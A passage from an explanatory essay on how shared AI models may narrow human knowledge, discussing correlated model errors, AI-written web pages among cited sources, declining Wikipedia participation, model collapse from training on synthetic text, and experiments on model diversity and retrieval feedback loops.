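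Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that people seldom rely on a source so blindly. They have usually chosen to trust it, they watch for signs that it has gone wrong, and they take responsibility for what they repeat. Their agreement can therefore add evidence even though they got their belief from someone else.

Both positions can be consistent with the arithmetic. If the neighbour accepts 90% of the model's right answers but only 60% of its wrong ones, her agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Agreement from an independent person who is right 60% of the time has the same effect, since 0.6/0.4 is also 1.5. If ten such neighbours check the answer independently of one another and all agree, they multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

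Lackey is probably right that most people exercise some judgment, since participants in experiments moved less towards a chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Goldman's point still applies, however, if everyone catches the same obvious mistakes and misses the same plausible ones. Ten neighbours then provide little more evidence than one. Language models show how much shared mistakes can weaken the evidence from agreement. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, but unanimous answers from independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

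### The case for a shared reference

People rarely vote on facts. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug dose or a tax deadline acts alone, and a better answer helps even if a million others get the same one. In the example of 101 people, an average of 40 are wrong on each question when they judge independently, and an average of ten when they use the shared model. The shared model's average is ten because all 101 people are wrong together on one question in ten and right on the rest.

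Whether that is an improvement depends on how fast the harm grows with the number of people who are wrong together. If ten mistaken people do ten times the harm of one, the shared model cuts the harm by three quarters. It still does less harm than independence if harm grows with the square of the number. Independence does less harm only if harm grows faster than about the 2.5th power, because 0.1 × 101^*k* exceeds 40.4^*k* only when *k* is above ln 10/ln 2.5 = 2.5. Bank runs and elections might meet that condition, since little happens until enough people act together. For most everyday questions, harm grows much more slowly.

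The comparison with 101 independent people also overstates how independent people were before language models. Most of them would have looked in an encyclopaedia or clicked on a search result, and many would have found the same page. If all 101 relied on one reference that was right 80% of the time, switching them all to a model that is right 90% of the time would raise the accuracy of both the individuals and the majority from 80% to 90%. Sourati and colleagues trace worries about earlier technologies back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, which raised the concern that writing would weaken memory. In their view, language models differ from those technologies because they supply finished reasoning. That difference matters most when people accept the reasoning without following its steps.

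A shared reference can also spread a correction to everyone at once, but mistakes don't necessarily last for less time. Suppose 1,000 reference books contain the same mistake, and each has one editor with a 10% chance per year of finding it. The average book stays wrong for ten years. If everyone switches to a single book with one such editor, that book also stays wrong for ten years on average. But if 30 of the editors move to that book and work independently, the chance that the mistake survives a year falls from 90% to 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

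Wikipedia comes close to this ideal for popular subjects, because the readers who want to fix an article all work on the same page. A language model can benefit from their work when it retrieves the page. When it answers from its weights, correcting its mistakes depends on how well its developer collects and acts on complaints. A developer with a billion users will receive far more complaints than the editor of an encyclopaedia could, and if it handled them well, it might correct mistakes faster than any earlier reference did.

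*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) finds another unexpected benefit of monoculture, this one for job applicants. It models a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs. Firms can't see an applicant's true value, so they either share one noisy estimate or each make their own. An applicant who scores well on the shared estimate gets an offer from every firm, so everyone hired gets their first choice. With separate estimates, an applicant may get an offer only from a firm they rank low. The number of people hired is the same either way, so applicants are better off on average when firms share an estimate.

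Firms are worse off with a shared estimate, though. With many separate estimates, strong applicants almost always impress at least one firm, and the people hired are almost exactly the best ones. This holds even if each firm's estimate is poor, provided extreme errors are rare enough. With a shared estimate, one unlucky score can shut a strong applicant out of every firm. Some applicants therefore face a choice between a better chance of their favourite job and a better chance of any job.

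The firms' side of the model is more relevant to error correction. If findings replace applicants and journals replace firms, a sound result that challenges the accepted view needs only one editor to recognise its value. If every editor screens submissions with the same model, one wrong verdict can keep the result out of every journal. Using different models would help, but less than their number suggests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap overstates how many were wrongly excluded.

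### Who has to stay independent

Condorcet's theorem gives every person an equal vote, which poorly describes how a society corrects a reference work. Suppose 96 of the 101 people adopt the model's answer, and the other five are specialists who work independently and are each right 95% of the time. If the 96 accept whatever most of the specialists conclude, the group is right 99.9% of the time, more often than the original crowd, even though 96 people no longer judge for themselves. If the specialists also adopt the model's answer, or if the others ignore them, the group is right 90% of the time.

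The limit of one sixth therefore matters when many people's judgments count equally, as in an election. For most factual questions, a few people able to check an answer are enough, as long as they still check and everyone else listens to them. Both conditions could fail more often as models improve. A reference that is right 99% of the time gives specialists less reason to check its answers and the public more reason to trust it over a specialist. The public would usually be right to do so, since most objections to a very reliable source are mistaken. A specialist with good evidence then needs a way to stand out from the many objectors who lack it, such as a measurement that others can repeat.

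Independent checking is easier in some subjects than in others. Geographers can use satellites to measure a river's length again without relying on any website or model. A historian who doubts the date of a battle may have only documents to consult, and most of them may derive from one chronicle. Checking the date then means going back to archives that few people read and that developers may never have digitised.

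## Do models narrow further when they learn from AI-written text?

Checking a model's answers against other sources is harder if a model wrote those sources too. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the longest river and repeats "the Nile" in a blog post. A later model that trains on the post or retrieves it has one more page supporting the Nile, although the post adds no new measurement. Meanwhile, people who got their answer from the assistant have less reason to visit Wikipedia or a specialist forum, so fewer of them write something new there. Later models would then learn from a web with more answers from earlier models and less other writing.

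Wikipedia has had a smaller version of this problem for years. In 2008, an American student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers used the name, and Wikipedia's editors later cited one of them as the source. In circular reporting like this, a page seems to have independent support for a claim because it cites a publication that copied the claim from that page. Wikipedia's edit history at least lets anyone check whether the claim was there before the cited source was published. Language models have no such history, and people who publish a model's answers seldom say that they came from a model.

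### AI-written pages among the cited sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four AI search systems 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified 3,056 of these pages, or 16%, as AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of the pages classified as AI-generated for a disclosure of AI use and found none.

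| System | Average pages cited per answer | Share of cited pages that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

ChatGPT's share is probably too low, because the calculation treats pages as human-written when the researchers couldn't extract their text. If the extraction failed as often for ChatGPT's pages as for the rest, its share would be about 10%. The detector also misses some AI writing. It made no mistakes on 400 test texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it misses the same proportion everywhere and never flags human writing, the overall share rises from 16% to 23%.

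*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports a much higher figure for ChatGPT. It classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, which has a tool for tracking AI prompts, and most of their questions asked for the best products, businesses or places, which are popular subjects for marketing. They also used a different detector and counted mixtures of human and AI writing as AI-generated. The share was 27.5% on their more general questions, so the amount of AI writing people encounter evidently depends a great deal on what they ask.

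Most of the AI-written pages came from obscure sites. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, the 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. The AI-written pages came from 1,754 domains, two thirds of which supplied only one such page each. Counting domains would give 1,754 separate sources, even if many repeated the output of the same few models. AI writing can therefore make sources look less concentrated while making them less independent.

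A detector classifies a page by its wording, though, not by where its claims came from. A reporter may have a model write up their own notes, and the page then adds new information to the web in a model's prose. Another writer may take a list of the best films from ChatGPT and rewrite it by hand. Only the second page feeds a model's answer back to later models, and no detector would flag it.

### Visits and contributions

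AI answers keep some people from visiting the sources. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this gap to compare search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German and French versions. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German ones and 4.8% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss occurred there, visits from American searches fell by 12% to 14%. The data end in December 2024, and Overviews have become much more common since, so the effect is probably larger now.

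Later figures are consistent with this but are weaker evidence about the cause. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation blamed chatbots and search summaries. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation also warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

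Losing volunteers would matter more for error correction than losing readers. In *Wikipedia at 25*, an essay written with help from Claude, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, explains that Wikipedia's editors have usually started as readers who noticed a mistake and clicked "edit". New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, although the number of edits rose by 37%. But registrations were already falling before ChatGPT existed. Henner doubts that AI is the main cause and suggests that younger people have moved from searching to scrolling.

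In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia and also found a long decline, with the number of people editing articles each month falling by 69%. After ChatGPT's release, edits to the pages where volunteers set and discuss policy dropped by 22% to 25% relative to article edits, but the long-term trend didn't change. Because article edits were the baseline, the study could not have detected a fall in them.

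*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) makes a stronger case for substitution. It fits an equation for Wikipedia's growth to the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the one for AI contributions rose from about zero to 0.96. These coefficients are the values that best fit the growth curve and don't measure who wrote which article. Anything else that changed after 2022 could have affected them.

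The evidence of an AI effect is clearer for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research finding that ChatGPT's release sharply reduced the number of questions. Some of the missing questions were presumably ones the site had already answered, so losing them would do later models little harm. AI answers seem to have increased contributions to Reddit, however. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to overviews, possibly because overviews link to Reddit so often.

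### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

People might respond to this narrowing by looking for what AI leaves out. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) built a computer model to find out when that would be enough to offset it. The model represents knowledge of a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the 100 latest samples.

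People earn more the closer their sample brings public knowledge to the true curve, and they judge the two kinds of sample by recent earnings. This gives the model a built-in correction, because when everyone neglects the tails, rare ideas become more valuable and some people will pay for them.

Whether the correction works depends mainly on how much cheaper AI samples are. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves with no overlap. With no discount on AI samples, the distance was 0.09. A 20% discount raised it to 0.22, and a 50% discount to 0.40. (Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40/0.09 is 4.4.) The distance also grew when people were slow to notice which samples were worth more.

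Two other assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that AI covers only ideas within a set distance of the middle. The default is 0.75 standard deviations, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. When AI covers two standard deviations and leaves out about 5%, it does little harm. The second is that every ten rounds, a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be all there is. Without this step, the tails become thinner but the loss doesn't keep growing.

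Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, so these distances don't predict anything about the real world. Peterson's model is more useful for showing which trends to watch. The range of claims in language models' answers widened between 2022 and 2025, which is an improvement because it corresponds to AI covering more of the curve. However, the price of an answer is also falling, and that is a change in the wrong direction.

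*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a different model, in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to general knowledge. AI agents that tailor advice to each person's situation remove the reason to make that effort. According to a summary from MIT, society is best off with modestly accurate AI, because very accurate AI can push general knowledge below a threshold from which it keeps falling. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but objects that the result depends on how much less effort people make, which the first paper did not measure. It also calls the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend. Both objections seem right, and the first applies to Peterson's model too, since nobody has measured how readily people look for what AI leaves out.

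### Training on earlier models' text

Models can lose rare ideas even if people's habits don't change. Suppose 5% of passages name the Amazon as the longest river, and a new model learns only from 50 passages the previous model wrote. There is an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that none of them mentions the Amazon. If that happens, no later model can recover it from that text. Sampling at a low temperature speeds up the loss. At a temperature of 0.5, each round squares the odds, so 19 to 1 for the Nile becomes about 130,000 to 1 after two rounds.

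Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of degradation "model collapse". Peterson reprints an example from their work, in which each generation of a small model was trained on the previous generation's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

A steady supply of human text limits the narrowing. If half of each new training set comes from people who still name the Amazon 5% of the time, the Amazon's share falls to about 2.5% but does not collapse, however many rounds follow. The size of the loss depends on how much independent human text each generation gets, which is why contributions to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow matter.

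### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models preserve more than a single model does. They split 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model. They did this with two model families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-2, starting with versions of about 125 million parameters.

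1. Each copy trains on its own share of the text.
2. Each copy then reads the 128-token passages in its original share and writes a 128-token continuation of each.
3. The researchers pool and shuffle all the continuations and divide them equally among the copies, which train on them in the next round.
4. In every round, the researchers measure each copy's perplexity on Wikipedia text kept out of training. Lower is better.

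The experiment had ten rounds of training, the first on real text and the rest on text the models had generated. The total amount of text per round was the same regardless of the number of models, so each of 16 models trained on 50,000 tokens per round, while a single model trained on all 800,000.

In the first round, the single model did best and the 16 did worst, as expected, since each of the 16 had seen less text. The single model then deteriorated quickly, while the 16 improved. Averaged over all the rounds so far, the single model stayed ahead for only three rounds with OPT and two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models did best in both families. Using four balanced the early disadvantage of giving each model less text against the later benefit of exchanging text with models that had learned something different. When Hodel and West extended the OPT runs to 20 rounds, the best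 number of models rose above four.

Differences between the models mattered more than their number. Two models trained on different segments of text did better than two trained on the same segment, and an OPT model paired with a GPT-2 model did better than two of either kind. Adding identical models didn't prevent the decline. Hodel and West's explanation is that a model gains little from text that reflects what it already knows, but a model that learned from other passages can still learn from that text.

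AI-written text may not have caused all of the decline. In one check, Hodel and West trained a single OPT model repeatedly on the same real text, and it seems to have declined about as much as the one trained on its own output. Repeated training on a small dataset makes a model worse at predicting new text, whoever wrote the dataset. Hodel and West acknowledge that this is an important contributor, but they argue that it can't explain all of the decline. GPT-2 did decline more when trained on its own output than when trained on real text.

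### Does the result apply to large systems?

Hodel and West made the experiment more realistic in several ways. When they replaced 10% of the AI-written text with real text in each round, every group did better, but the single model improved most, so the advantage of having several models shrank. The best number of models hardly changed. Adding more randomness to the models' writing also barely affected the best number.

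Variety helped more when the models were larger. With versions of about 350 million parameters, using 16 models worked best over ten rounds in both families. More data had a less consistent effect. It raised the best number of models for the larger OPT model over short periods, made little difference for the smaller OPT model, and lowered the number for GPT-2. Today's leading models are thousands of times larger and train on roughly a million times as much text, so it is very uncertain whether these trends apply to them.

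Human text also probably makes up far more than a tenth of a real corpus, because a developer can keep all the human text it has already collected and add new pages to it. In the Amazon example, raising the human share from 10% to 90% would raise the level at which the Amazon settles from about 0.5% to 4.5%. I therefore expect a much slower loss in practice than in the experiment.

Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts Wikipedia's wording on average. It doesn't directly show whether the model still mentions the Amazon or whether several models give the same wrong answer.

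Even if the result carries over, competition between companies wouldn't provide the variety that helped in the experiment, because the leading developers crawl much the same web, whereas Hodel and West's models began with separate texts. Splitting that web among the developers would make every model worse at first. The benefit would appear only after several generations and go to everyone, so no company has a good reason to volunteer. Training some models on text that others haven't used would avoid the initial loss in quality, and the small overlap between Common Corpus and FineWeb suggests that such text exists.

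### When a model retrieves its own answers

Retrieval can feed AI-written text back to models without any retraining. Druck and Smith simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In their most realistic version, they started with the pages ChatGPT had cited for a question and had the model answer the question ten times from those pages. The model then expanded one of its answers into an article, which they added to the collection of pages. They searched the collection again and repeated the process for 30 rounds.

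A question about products, people or places counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. In the largest test, with 742 such questions, the share that had collapsed rose from 7% to 74%. Across all versions of the simulation, 79.6% of runs ended in collapse. Nothing similar happened when no articles were added.

A single article raised the share of collapsed questions from 3% to 23% in a version of the experiment that replaced one original page per round. The model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages by people. Its articles answered the question more directly, but they still had an advantage of about 26 percentage points after Druck and Smith controlled for eight measures of quality. The model seems to favour either its own conclusions or its own style, and the experiment can't separate the two.

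Which answers survived depended partly on chance. In nine runs of one question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, different names remained each time. Even items that every answer had mentioned at the start disappeared in 7% to 10% of cases. On the real web, the process happens only once, so everyone who asked would see the same answers, even though they had survived partly by chance.

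The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of the process, because every new article answered exactly the question the model would face next and nobody else published anything in the meantime. Druck and Smith also left out factual questions with one right answer, so the results apply best to recommendations and other matters of judgement, where agreement among pages is easy to mistake for consensus.

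### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Better training data is the most thoroughly tested remedy. In the studies Hodel and West review, adding fresh human text or filtering and correcting the AI-written text slowed the decline but in most experiments didn't stop it. Checking rewritten text against its source, as Tencent's researchers did, keeps out many of the unsupported claims that a model adds, but not the source's mistakes.

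Models' answers became more diverse up to August 2025, while AI writing was spreading across the web, so any narrowing from AI-written text was too weak to outweigh improvements from other causes. But diversity might have risen further without AI-written text, and much of the text those models learned from was written before ChatGPT's release.

Removing AI-written pages from search results is difficult. A detector that misses 31% of them would leave many in the results, and in the simulations one article was sometimes enough. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to block text written by language models, which protects one important source if they can recognise it.

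Retrieving a wider range of pages is a promising way to counter this loop, but it is largely untested. Retrieval widens the range of claims in models' answers when the pages are varied. Druck and Smith also found that collapse was less common when the model received shorter excerpts, perhaps because no single excerpt then gave a complete answer. They list removing near-duplicate results as a possible remedy but haven't tested it. It would help only where the web still contains different views.

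Consulting several models may become less useful as models keep learning from AI-written text, because a second model is a poor check on the first if it has drawn on the first one's answers. Druck and Smith cite a simulation in which different models that shared one collection of documents grew more alike over time.

People can also break the loop by learning for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the result that easy copying may leave a population no better off, because people who copy stop keeping track of a changing world. The paradox remained when the simulations added an AI system that learned from the population, but it went away when people could relearn something for themselves after a copied answer had failed. That remedy suits cases where the failure is obvious, such as a faulty recipe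 or a program that won't run, but someone who is wrong about the length of the Nile may never have a reason to find out.
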